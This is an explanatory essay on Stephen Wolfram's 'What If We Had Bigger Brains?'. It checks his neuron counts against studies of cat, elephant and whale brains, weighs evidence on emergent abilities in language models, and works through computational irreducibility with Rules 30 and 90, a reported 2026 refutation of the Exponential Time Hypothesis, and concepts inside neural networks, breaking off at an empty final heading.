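# Stephen Wolfram's essay "What If We Had Bigger Brains?"

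## The essay and its starting point: cat brains, human brains and larger ones

Stephen Wolfram published the essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* on his website on 21 May 2025. Wolfram is a physicist and computer scientist who runs the software company Wolfram Research and has spent about four decades developing its programming language, the Wolfram Language. In the essay, he asks what biological or artificial minds with many more neurons than ours could do and understand.

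Wolfram starts by comparing cat brains with human brains. By his figures, a cat has about 100 million neurons and no compositional language, which combines words into phrases and sentences to make new meanings. Humans have about 100 billion neurons, a thousand times as many, and do have compositional language. Wolfram asks what would become possible with another thousandfold increase, to 100 trillion neurons, and whether we could even imagine understanding it.

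Wolfram read the essay aloud and took questions in an episode of The Stephen Wolfram Podcast. He also discussed it with the AI researcher Joscha Bach at the Internet Archive in San Francisco, at the first event of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC). The event, *Conscious AI Meetup w/ Stephen Wolfram*, drew 367 people, and its announcement included the question of why elephants are not smarter than humans. The same question came up about whales, which have bigger brains than humans but don't build rockets, in *Are Humans Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast Into the Impossible. The first comment in the thread that nsoonhui opened on the forum Hacker News also mentioned elephants and whales.

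### Wolfram's model of a brain

Wolfram is asking about brains and other systems he calls "brain-like", which take in a great deal of sensory data and reduce it to a few decisions about what to do next. This is narrower than computation in general, where he holds that almost any system above a low threshold of complexity can already carry out computations as sophisticated as any other, so a bigger one gains nothing in that respect.

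The human brain takes input from a few million sensors, mostly light receptors in the eyes and touch receptors in the skin. About 100 billion neurons process the signals over about 100 trillion connections, with perhaps a billion neurons firing at any moment. A few times a second, structures in the lower part of the brain take what Wolfram describes as a majority vote to determine what the body's few hundred "actuators" (basically muscles) do next. The number of neurons is fixed. An adult's working memory, which the brain can read and write while it thinks, holds only 5 to 7 items, and Wolfram thinks this is one reason people can't run computer code in their heads. People also have just one thread of experience. He guesses that this is because brains arose to help animals decide where to move, and an animal can't go in two directions at once.

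A large language model, a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), fits this description well. It passes a stretch of text through layers of artificial neurons and ends by selecting a single next token. The main difference Wolfram sees is that brains mix learning with thinking, whereas a language model does all its learning first. He doubts that the core abilities of either depend much on the details of how it is built, but he thinks size matters relative to the number of relevant features in the world.

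Wolfram expects fairly mechanical gains from a brain that is larger but has the same architecture. It should take in more input, hold more in working memory and keep more concepts apart. It would probably also be slower, because it would have to process more data before each decision, and animals with small brains do tend to react faster. A bigger brain should also control more moving parts. A millipede's brain seems to manage only a couple of patterns of leg movement, and Wolfram imagines that a larger one could manage many. He writes that people learned to fly helicopters but never managed quadcopters until digital flight controllers handled most of the control, because quadcopters had too many degrees of freedom for brains like ours.

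The quadcopter is a poor example of what a bigger brain makes possible. It has four rotor speeds to set, and a helicopter pilot also works about four controls. The flight controller's advantage is speed, since it corrects the rotors many times between two decisions of a human brain, and it runs on a small chip. If bigger brains are slower, as Wolfram expects, they should be worse at making these corrections.

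### What the neuron counts show

The essay's figure of 100 million neurons for the cat is too low. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) used a method called the isotropic fractionator. They dissolved half of one cat's brain into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in samples under a microscope and doubled the result. They estimated that the whole brain had about 1.2 billion neurons, twelve times Wolfram's figure. The cerebral cortex, the outer sheet that neuroscientists most associate with higher cognition, had 250 million, two and a half times his figure.

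His 100 billion for humans is a rough figure too. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found that it became common in the literature around 1991 with no clear study behind it. The usual modern figure of 86 billion comes from four male brains. A later count of five female brains averaged 67 billion, and Goriely concludes that the average could be between 61 and 99 billion.

If humans have 86 billion neurons and cats have 1.2 billion, the step from cat to human is about seventyfold, not a thousandfold. For the cortex alone, it is 65-fold. The next step, to 100 trillion neurons, is still more than a thousandfold. So the two steps aren't equal, although much of the question's appeal comes from treating them as equal.

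Elephants are a problem for any simple version of the premise. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where they may handle signals from the trunk and from very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as ours but has 5.6 billion neurons to our 16.3 billion, so elephants rank below us if we count only cortical neurons. The weight of the cortex is an even worse guide than the total number of neurons in the brain. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues found that a brown bear's cortex has about ten times the mass of a cat's but the same number of neurons.

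Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37.2 billion neurons in its neocortex (nearly all of the cortex), almost twice the human number by the same method. They gave no figure for the whole brain. They used stereology, counting about 200 neurons per animal in tiny sampled volumes and multiplying up.

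Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, think that such counts are far too high. They used the isotropic fractionator on half of a minke whale's brain and got 3.2 billion cortical neurons, where an earlier stereological study had 12.8 billion. The two methods roughly agreed on the number of other cells in the cortex, so the dispute is specifically about neurons. They predict from brain mass that the short-finned pilot whale, a close relative of Mortensen's species, has about 3.0 billion cortical neurons.

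They blame the high count on undersampling, which seems an incomplete explanation. Small samples should give scattered results, some of them too low, but all ten of Mortensen and colleagues' whales had counts between 29 and 46 billion neurons. Still, the high count would require neurons packed more than ten times as densely as the trend across other non-primate mammals predicts, so the low count is more likely to be right.

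| Animal | Whole brain | Cortex | Brains counted | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 1.2 billion | 0.25 billion | 1 | Jardim-Messeder and colleagues |
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion | 4 | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 1 | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Minke whale | 57 billion | 3.2 billion | 1 | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
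| Long-finned pilot whale | no count | 37.2 billion (disputed) | 10 | Mortensen and colleagues |

Even setting whales aside, the cat is an odd place to start, because apes are much closer to us. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give 6 to 7 billion cortical neurons for the chimpanzee and 8 to 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans. Whatever separates their communication from human language therefore arose within a two- to threefold difference in the number of neurons. Individual humans differ by more than that. *The uniqueness of the human brain* collects three studies in which counts for individual human cortices ranged from 7 billion to 32 billion neurons. Some of that spread must be measurement error, but it leaves little room for a sharp threshold in the number of neurons. Wolfram mentions in passing that cats and dogs may lack compositional language only because they lack the hardware to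 talk.

### Relative size and architecture

Wolfram acknowledges that some larger animals have larger brains than we do, and that Neanderthals did too. He replies that one should consider brain size relative to the animal, or the "amount of brain for a given amount of sensory input". The nearest standard measure is the encephalization quotient, which is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body. Consistent with Wolfram's reply, humans score highest, at 7 to 8, compared with around 3 for whales and dolphins and 1.3 for the African elephant. But Herculano-Houzel and colleagues point out that the quotient also ranks the elephant level with the camel, and capuchin monkeys above the great apes, and neither ranking matches how these animals behave.

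The reply also creates a problem for Wolfram's starting question. If the ratio is what matters, we can't predict anything from a count of 100 trillion neurons without knowing how much input they receive, and he expects bigger brains to take in more. For an AI without a body, it isn't obvious what to divide by.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues favor the absolute number of neurons, especially in the cortex, as the best guide to cognitive ability. This is closer to Wolfram's opening idea than his own reply is, and it fits the case of elephants. It is unclear how far it holds in general, and according to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, the evidence is ambiguous even for primates, the most studied group. Within single species, guppies from lines with larger brains seem to perform better, but researchers have not found a similar effect of neuron number in laboratory mice.

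In *Beyond scaling*, Werbos and Wack (2026) reject the idea that size makes the difference. They sort mammals into four levels (rodent, primate, human, cetacean) and claim that no lineage reached a higher one by adding more of the same. They say each level has its own way of sending feedback through the brain for learning. Primates can learn by watching because they have mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another act. Across ten species, one type of cortical neuron follows a common rule for its density of ion channels, the pores that carry its electrical signals. Only human neurons have a lower density than the rule predicts, and the energy this saves may go into long-range connections. Whales and dolphins lack a layer of cortex that land mammals use for input.

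The most serious problem for Wolfram here is the amount of wiring a larger brain would need. Across 59 mammal species, the volume of white matter (the long-distance cabling) grows as the volume of grey matter (which holds the cell bodies) to the power 1.23, so a brain with twice the grey matter has about 2.3 times the white matter. Werbos and Wack put the volume of human white matter at roughly 77 percent of that of grey matter. If the grey matter grew a thousandfold by the same rule, the white matter would take up nearly four times as much space as the grey. Wolfram notes that larger brains devote a larger share to connections, but he doesn't account for this extra volume when he imagines a brain with more neurons and the same structure.

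The four levels themselves are less certain. The top one depends on the disputed figure of 37 billion, which Werbos and Wack compare with a human figure from the other counting method. They also acknowledge that nobody has recorded from a cetacean brain during complex behavior. There is some evidence, too, that the step from other primates to humans did involve scaling up the same kind of brain. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues describe the human cortex as having about as many neurons as expected for a primate cortex of its mass.

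### Thresholds in neural networks

Wolfram has more direct evidence from AI than from animals. He writes that neural networks seem to have passed a series of capability thresholds as they have grown. In a livestream on 31 October 2025, he listed some "step breakthroughs" in machine learning: image identification around 2011, then speech-to-text, image generation and language generation. But these came with new designs and new data as well as bigger networks, so they don't show the effect of size alone.

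Research on language models comes closer to isolating it. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in these models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a model performs at chance on some task until it reaches a certain scale, and then does far better. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples.

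A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose an answer is ten digits long and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a fully correct answer counts, the model's expected score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, that score rises from under 1 percent to 11 percent to 60 percent, so it jumps even though the model improves steadily. On a smooth measure, such as the probability the model gives to each correct token, the jump disappears. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their conclusion that emergent abilities "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics".

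That did not settle the question. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Du and colleagues, who arranged models by how well they predict text instead of by size. They found abilities that appear once the prediction error falls below a certain point, and this threshold remained even with smooth measures. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) records a more modest explanation, that larger models may simply be better at using the examples in a prompt.

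Luck also matters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models with different random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. On tasks that test whether a model can handle longer inputs than it was trained on, the results fell into a high cluster and a low one. Depending on the seed, the ability seems to appear suddenly or improve smoothly as models grow.

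*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracks this during training in small language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. An ability appears abruptly when the model learns which earlier tokens it must attend to for the task. The timing depends partly on chance, and larger models are more likely to succeed.

So some thresholds are real, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also holds, though scoring and the mixing of different tasks partly explain many of the reported ones. This gives Wolfram qualified support. Size raises the odds that a network acquires an ability, but that is a weak basis for guessing what would follow cat and human brains in the series. The units also don't match, since researchers measure networks in parameters, most of which correspond to connections, and by Wolfram's own figures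 the human brain already has 100 trillion connections.

### One thread of thought or several

The single thread of experience in Wolfram's model is open to doubt even for humans. In the Hacker News discussion of *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the reader necovek objected that practice lets people do several things in parallel, as when a tennis player no longer has to concentrate on posture and grip separately. The essay offers a partial answer, which is that practice presumably organizes part of the brain's unconscious activity so that the conscious thread needn't attend to it. This preserves the single thread of experience but weakens the idea that a person produces a single stream of actions. Whales are a stranger case, because belugas sleep with half the brain at a time and can move their eyes independently, as Mortensen and colleagues mention. They still fit Wolfram's explanation, which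 requires only that an animal swim in one direction at a time, as a half-asleep beluga does.

The AI systems of late 2026 reason at length before they answer, use outside tools and work in teams of agents. Long reasoning changes the model least, because the system still produces one token after another in a single thread, but it does change the memory. Wolfram grants that brains and language models have an "outer loop" that feeds output back in as input, but calls it limited. A system that writes pages of intermediate steps and reads them back has a far larger loop, and resembles a person with a notepad more than a person holding seven items in mind.

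In the October 2025 livestream, Wolfram counted this technique, usually called chain-of-thought reasoning, among several "incremental engineering improvements" that had not produced major gains. He saw little evidence that the underlying models would get much better. That judgment has held up poorly, since models that reason at length now take on long technical projects that the models of 2022 could not have started.

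Wolfram's account included tools from the start. The outcome of some processes can only be learned by running every step, and he expects both humans and language models to hand such work to a computer. A model together with its computer is not strictly brain-like, because the computer is not bound by the limits on memory and running time that define the term. A single stream of decisions still determines what to compute, and that stream has its own limits. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, a January 2026 paper, studies one agent choosing among many skills and finds that the effect of adding more skills depends on how easily the agent confuses them.

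Teams depart further from the model. Wolfram describes two ways to have many threads of thought. In a "multiway" mind, the threads branch and merge, and he imagines a language model that generates a graph of texts instead of a single text. He says this takes a different architecture, so adding neurons won't produce it. In a society, each brain keeps its own thread and language connects them. Agents that split up a job and send each other messages are a society in this sense, while a system that starts several lines of reasoning and merges the results is closer to a multiway mind.

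He also guesses that bigger brains could sustain more complicated societies, but would still need something like language. He reasons that patterns of neural activity differ from one brain to the next, so a mind has to put its thoughts into words for another to understand them. Copies of one AI model have identical weights, so a pattern of activity could transfer exactly between them. Wolfram doesn't consider what a society of such minds would be like.

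## Computations with no shortcut, and the limit they set on every mind

In Wolfram's account, bigger brains, copied minds and teams of agents all face the same limit. He found it in programs far simpler than a brain, called elementary cellular automata. Each one is a row of black and white cells with a rule for producing the next row. A cell's new color depends only on the old colors of the cell and its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbers from 0 to 255. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), he recalls running all of them on a computer in 1981 and finding that rule 30 didn't behave simply, though he had assumed that simple rules would.

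### Rule 90 and Rule 30

In Rule 90, a new cell is left XOR right, so it is black if exactly one of its two neighbors was black. In Rule 30, a new cell is left XOR (center OR right). If the center and right cells were both white, the new cell has the same color as the old left one, and otherwise it has the opposite color. Here are both rules run from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white:

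| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
| :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 10100000101 | 11011110111 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Only every second cell of a row can be black. If those cells are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on from the left, cell k of row n is black exactly when the binomial coefficient C(n, k) is odd. This is because each coefficient is the sum of two in the row above, and the sum is odd when exactly one of those two is odd. For row 5 the coefficients are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1, so the black cells are 0, 1, 4 and 5.

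C(n, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of n, so we don't need to work out the coefficient itself. Running Rule 90 to row one million takes about a trillion cell updates, but checking any cell in that row only requires comparing 20 binary digits.

Nobody knows a comparable formula for Rule 30. Its center column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and looks random from there on. Finding the millionth cell more or less requires running the rule.

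### Irreducibility, equivalence and pockets

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to find its outcome is to run its steps one after another. This can't be strictly true of Rule 30, since a table of the 32 possible five-cell patterns lets you run it two steps at a time. So the claim has to be that an irreducible process has no shortcut like the formula for Rule 90, which saves a large and growing share of the work.

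Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the thesis that almost all systems above a low threshold of complexity perform equally sophisticated computations. Predicting a system also requires computation. Wolfram argues that if the predictor's computation is no more sophisticated than the system's, the predictor can't systematically reach the result in fewer steps than the system takes.

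This argument has a gap. Two systems can compute exactly the same things and still need very different numbers of steps. A program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that uses long multiplication can run on the same computer, but the second will finish long before the first. So irreducibility also requires the assumption that the system isn't wasting steps.

Even an irreducible process can have regularities that let us predict some of its features without running every step. Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility, and Rule 30 has one at its left edge. From row 2 on, every row begins 1, 1, 0. The fourth cell of a new row depends on the second, third and fourth cells of the row before. It equals 1 XOR (0 OR the old fourth cell), which is the opposite of the old fourth cell, so the fourth cell alternates forever. It is white (0) in row 2, so it is white in every even-numbered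 row after that, including row one million.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Some computations have no shortcut. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. By the time hierarchy theorem, proved in the 1960s, for any reasonable time limit there are problems a computer can solve within that limit but not in substantially less time. These results apply to any mind that works by computation.

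Some cellular automata are hard in this way too. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can run any program encoded in its starting row. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later showed that it can do so without much slowdown. Therefore, no formula as fast as Rule 90's can work for Rule 110 from every starting row.

There is no such proof for Rule 30. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize*, a page about a contest over a very small universal machine, names the universality of Rule 30 as probably the most striking open problem of the same kind. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram wrote that he had wondered about three simpler questions for more than 35 years. He offered $10,000 for the answer to each, and Silicon UK lists them:

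- Does the center column always remain non-periodic?
- Does each color occur equally often, on average, in the center column?
- Does computing the nth cell of the column take at least on the order of n steps?

Nobody appears to have won an award for any of them by December 2026. The third is the closest to asking whether Rule 30 is irreducible. A yes would rule out a formula like Rule 90's, but it would still leave room for a large shortcut. Running the rule to row n takes about n² cell updates, so a proof that nobody can do better than n would still allow a method that cuts a trillion updates to a million.

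Wolfram's best-known example of irreducibility is a conjecture, supported by decades in which no one has found a shortcut. The Principle of Computational Equivalence is also a conjecture, and it is harder to test because its terms "almost all" and "equally sophisticated" have no agreed precise meaning.

Wolfram also claims that every irreducible system has infinitely many pockets of reducibility. He calls this a "fundamental fact" in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* but doesn't prove it there. A version of it can be proved for Rule 30 started from one black cell. Each cell, counted from the left edge, depends on its own previous value and those of the two cells before it. If those two cells repeat in a cycle, it must eventually repeat too, in a cycle at most twice as long as theirs. The first few cells repeat, so every later one eventually does, which gives infinitely many regularities.

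But these cycles are nearly useless for the center column. The center cell of row n is number n + 1 from the left, so each step down the column needs a new cycle. A system can have infinitely many pockets of reducibility and still have none where we want one. For Wolfram's argument about brains, the important questions are how many pockets are useful and how hard they are to find, and knowing that there are infinitely many doesn't answer either.

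### Simplifying the 256 rules

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked systematically for useful pockets in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004) and a longer paper that followed. They grouped cells into blocks of two, three or four and replaced each block with a single cell, which physicists call coarse-graining. Then they looked for a rule that would correctly predict the blocks without the details inside them.

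In Rule 146, for example, a new cell is black only if the old cell and its two neighbors were 111, 100 or 001 (1 is black), and from a random start the pattern looks chaotic. The cells can be grouped into blocks of three, with a block counted as black only if all three cells are black. Three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, and so from nine in a row three steps earlier. A block is therefore black only if it and both neighboring blocks were black three steps earlier. The blocks follow Rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily until they vanish.

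Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. One of them was Rule 110, so even a system that can run any program can be predictable at a larger scale. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these that swap left with right or black with white. They couldn't tell whether larger blocks would have worked for these 16.

The figure of 240 makes the rules sound more predictable than they are. In the Rule 146 example, a random start contains few blocks that are entirely black, and those disappear almost immediately. The coarse rule then correctly predicts an all-white pattern, even though the original cells keep changing. How useful a coarse-graining is depends on whether the information it keeps matters to anyone.

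### The limit on minds

Wolfram argues that the world is full of irreducible processes, and that a brain has neither the time nor the memory to run them. Animals survive, in his account, because the things that matter most to them fall in pockets of reducibility. A person crossing a road, for example, can treat a car as one object moving at a steady speed and ignore nearly everything happening inside it.

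On this view, a bigger brain can hold more pockets of reducibility in mind at once and so model the world more precisely. But most of what happens lies outside those pockets, however big the brain is, and Wolfram writes that full irreducibility "will always in effect ultimately overpower" bigger brains. He imagines cuttlefish that communicate by running cellular automata on their skins. Decoding such a message would generally take an irreducible amount of computation, which no standard brain-like system could manage.

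He also thinks bigger brains of the same kind would find the same core laws of physics. In his theory, those laws follow from the observer having limited computing power and believing that it persists through time with a single thread of experience. Adding neurons would not change either of these features. This argument depends on his own program for fundamental physics, which is far from established.

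Wolfram calls the combined result of running all possible computations the ruliad. He pictures each mind as occupying a region of it, with bigger minds occupying larger regions. A mind that spanned the whole ruliad, he argues, would no longer have a coherent thread of individual existence.

This conclusion comes more from his definition of a mind than from irreducibility. If having a mind means reducing a great deal of input to one stream of decisions, then something that carries out every computation and selects none of them doesn't have one. That seems right, but every finite mind is infinitely far from this case, so the argument gives no reason to expect a brain with 100 trillion neurons, or a trillion times more, to be any less of a mind.

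### Neural networks as predictors

In 2024, Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts in a cellular automaton. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters to predict the bottom half of each pattern from the top half, using 32 million examples from one automaton, each 64 cells wide. The network basically got the continuation right when the behavior was simple, but its predictions for complicated behavior were often only "vaguely right", with the details wrong. More training reduced the error for a while, and then the improvement seemed to level off, though Wolfram noticed sudden drops in the error along the way and couldn't rule out more.

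He got a similar result with a smooth curve like the graph of a weight moving on a spring. Small networks reproduced the part of the curve they had trained on but failed to extend it. Larger networks did better but still failed, and changing the activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) changed the shape of the wrong prediction.

These networks were tiny even for 2024, and the test can't show whether the network failed because no shortcut exists or because it didn't learn the rule. The second explanation is plausible because a network with 59 layers has room to carry out quite a few steps of a simple rule one after another. Mikhail Burtsev's *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) offers some evidence on this question. Burtsev trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on many different rules. They learned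 to predict the next row accurately, but did much worse at predicting several rows ahead if they couldn't produce the rows in between. Deeper networks did better.

That fits Wolfram's view fairly well, because the networks succeeded by doing more steps. It also makes his experiment less relevant to the AI systems of late 2026, which can write a short program for the rule and run it. He allowed for this at the time, saying that an AI that can run the rule can predict everything, but only by doing all the computation the rule requires.

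### What a shared limit leaves open

Irreducibility limits humans and AI systems alike, so we can't infer from it how far AI might surpass us. Similarly, the speed of light limits both bicycles and rockets but doesn't determine how much faster a rocket is. Wolfram would probably accept this, since he says his argument applies just as well to "AI minds" and expects larger minds to reach pockets of reducibility that we can't. When he writes in *Can AI Solve Science?* that the answer to whether AI can solve all of science is "inevitably and firmly no", he is comparing AI with a completed science, not with human scientists.

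How much a bigger mind gains also depends on the kind of problem. Suppose it has a thousand times our computing power. If running Rule 30 to row n takes n² steps, it can get about 32 times as far down the center column as we can. If a problem has n yes-or-no variables and the only method is to try all 2ⁿ combinations, it can handle just ten more variables than we can. Irreducibility therefore comes much closer to making all minds equal in the second case.

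Wolfram's claim that there are infinitely many pockets of reducibility makes the limit less reassuring. If there are always more useful pockets to find, a larger mind would never run out of ways to know more than we do. Humans already use computers for the step-by-step work, so an AI's advantage would lie mostly in finding pockets, and Wolfram gives no upper limit on that.

### When a rough answer will do

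People rarely need every detail. A weather forecast is useful even if it doesn't track the path of each air molecule, and Israeli and Goldenfeld's results show that a coarse description can sometimes be exactly right about the features it keeps. If most of what minds care about is predictable in this way, irreducibility might matter very little in practice.

Wolfram has two replies. The first is that small errors grow. Once his network's prediction went slightly off track, its later predictions got worse. Rule 30 is an especially bad case. If one cell is changed, the right-hand edge of the affected region moves exactly one cell to the right at every step, because flipping a cell's left neighbor always flips the cell's next value if the cell and its right neighbor are unchanged. The second reply is that we don't choose all our questions, because nature forces some of them on us. In the later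 essay he adds that irreducibility guarantees surprises, which can make even obscure details matter.

The first reply is strong for exact predictions and weak for statistical ones. Predicting the color of the millionth cell in Rule 30's center column requires the exact computation. But it's probably safe to bet that about half of the first million cells are black, although a proof that the colors balance in the long run would answer the second prize question. The reply about surprises is harder to assess, because irreducibility implies that some things will surprise us, but not how often those things will be important.

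### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A belief that no shortcut exists can also be wrong. Until October 2026, many results in computer science depended on one such belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem whose input is a formula such as (x OR y OR NOT z) AND (NOT x OR z OR w). Each bracket joins three variables or their negations with OR, and AND joins the brackets. The task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ assignments to try.

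Methods faster than trying every possibility have long existed. But as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the exponential time hypothesis held that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). If so, better algorithms could lower the constant in the exponent, but not arbitrarily close to zero. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999, and researchers used it to argue that the known methods for many other problems were close to the best possible.

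It is false. OpenAI announced a disproof by one of its models on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The algorithm in the disproof runs in roughly 2 to the power n(log log n)/√(log n) time, up to constant factors in the exponent. Since (log log n)/√(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, no fixed c works. The algorithm also counts the solutions, and a slightly weaker version of the result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

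*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an independent disproof, also with a Lean proof. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that within about a month, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had simplified the argument to an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages, with extensive help from ChatGPT.

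The shortcut is real, but nobody will ever use this version of it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculates from OpenAI's own parameters that even the best version of the algorithm is an exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow points out that the result also gives nothing new for other hard problems such as Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman. Many of the lower bounds that depended on the hypothesis may still be true, but they now need other support.

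This should lower our confidence in any particular claim of irreducibility in Wolfram's argument. The case for Rule 30 rests on the same kind of evidence as the case for 3-SAT did. People have looked for a large shortcut for Rule 30 for decades and haven't found one, but far more specialists had looked for one for 3-SAT. There were other such surprises in 2026. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) lists the Erdős unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture among the widely held beliefs that AI helped to overturn that year. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, but almost everyone had expected it to be true.

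Wolfram could describe the new algorithm as one more pocket of reducibility, and he did predict that AI would help to find such pockets. But he could say the same of any shortcut, and if every failure to find one counts as irreducibility, no single discovery could count against him. Discoveries like this can't refute the part of his argument that rests on theorems. Those theorems prove that some computations have no shortcut, but they don't establish that Rule 30, or most of nature, is an example.

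AI can also find the limit on how far a computation can be shortened. Pagel describes a November 2026 result from OpenAI on multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, a basic operation in much of computing. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and many researchers had hoped that the true exponent was 2. OpenAI announced a proof that it is exactly 9/4.

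## Concepts inside neural networks that have no human words

Wolfram expects more from a bigger brain mainly because it could hold more concepts. In his account, each concept reflects a pocket of reducibility, something regular enough to be worth treating as one thing. For example, a brain or neural network that recognizes rocks maps images of them in many shapes and kinds of light to the same stable pattern of activity, which Wolfram calls an attractor. That pattern acts as the concept and doesn't preserve the differences between the inputs.

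The pattern would be very hard to describe. Since it differs from one brain to the next, a word such as "rock" works by leading the listener's brain to its own pattern for rocks. Wolfram thinks words work similarly within a single brain, because the activity around a thought keeps changing and only something robust lasts.

### How many words a brain can hold

Wolfram writes that human languages tend to have perhaps 30,000 common words, and he asks whether that number comes from the size of our brains. Thirty thousand is about right for one person's vocabulary. Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated in 2016 that an average 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows 42,000 words, counting "run", "runs" and "running" as one. The lowest 5 percent know about 27,000 and the highest 5 percent about 52,000. The average falls to 11,100 if all the words built on the same root count as one.

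People probably stop learning words because the remaining ones come up too rarely to be worth learning, rather than because the brain can't hold more. Brysbaert and colleagues estimated that people learn another 6,000 words between the ages of 20 and 60, and many people learn a second or third language. Large English dictionaries also list hundreds of thousands of words. Wolfram similarly says that we could name the patterns of clouds in detail but don't need to.

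Wolfram suggests that a bigger brain might handle millions of words. Its grammar would probably be shallower, because one word could replace what now takes a nested phrase. Communication would be faster, but there would be less room to adjust a meaning by changing a word or two, and the language would take longer to learn. Technical jargon already works like this. A doctor can say "tachycardia" instead of "a resting heart rate that is too fast", but had to learn the term and can't easily use it to say something slightly different. However, a larger working memory would allow deeper nesting, so it isn't clear whether the grammar would be shallower overall.

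A vocabulary a thousand times larger would speed up communication only modestly. A word chosen from 30,000 carries at most log₂ 30,000 ≈ 15 bits of information, and a word chosen from 30 million carries at most about 25, or two-thirds more. The larger vocabulary would also need longer words on average if it used the same sounds, which would cancel much of the gain.

Learning the words would be a much greater burden. Someone who knows 42,000 words at age 20 has learned nearly six a day. At that rate, learning a million words would take almost 500 years. An AI system can read far more in training than a person can in a lifetime, so this prediction is more plausible for AI than for biological brains.

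### Interconcept space

In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (2023), Wolfram used an image generator to explore concepts we have no words for. The generator starts from random pixels and changes them step by step toward a picture that fits a description. In his setup, "a cat in a party hat" is a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Most points don't match any familiar description, but the network can make an image from any of them.

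Wolfram got recognizable cats near the cat point. Farther out, the images became stranger, until sometimes only the cat's hat was left, and then they turned into abstract patterns. He describes a "cat island" surrounded by interconcept space, his name for the possible images or ideas that lie between those for which humans have concepts. Points chosen at random most often gave textures. The most common recognizable things were people, including many headless torsos, which he attributes to fashion photos in the training data. He also tried to imitate an alien mind by setting the weights in one of the network's 391 modules to zero. Depending on the module, this could change only the cat's expression or leave only noise.

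Wolfram estimates that each island of human concepts fills about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of the space. The figure is so small mostly because the space has so many dimensions. If we treat the island and the whole space as balls, volume grows as the radius to the power 2,304, so an island with 55 percent of the radius of the whole space would have only about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of its volume.

Wolfram describes a concept as a pattern that many different inputs lead to. These experiments show that there is room for other concepts, but they don't show any inputs settling at a random point between a cat and a dog, so an unnamed image from there isn't necessarily a concept. To find concepts that a network actually uses, researchers have to look at its activity on real inputs.

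### Searching for emergent concepts

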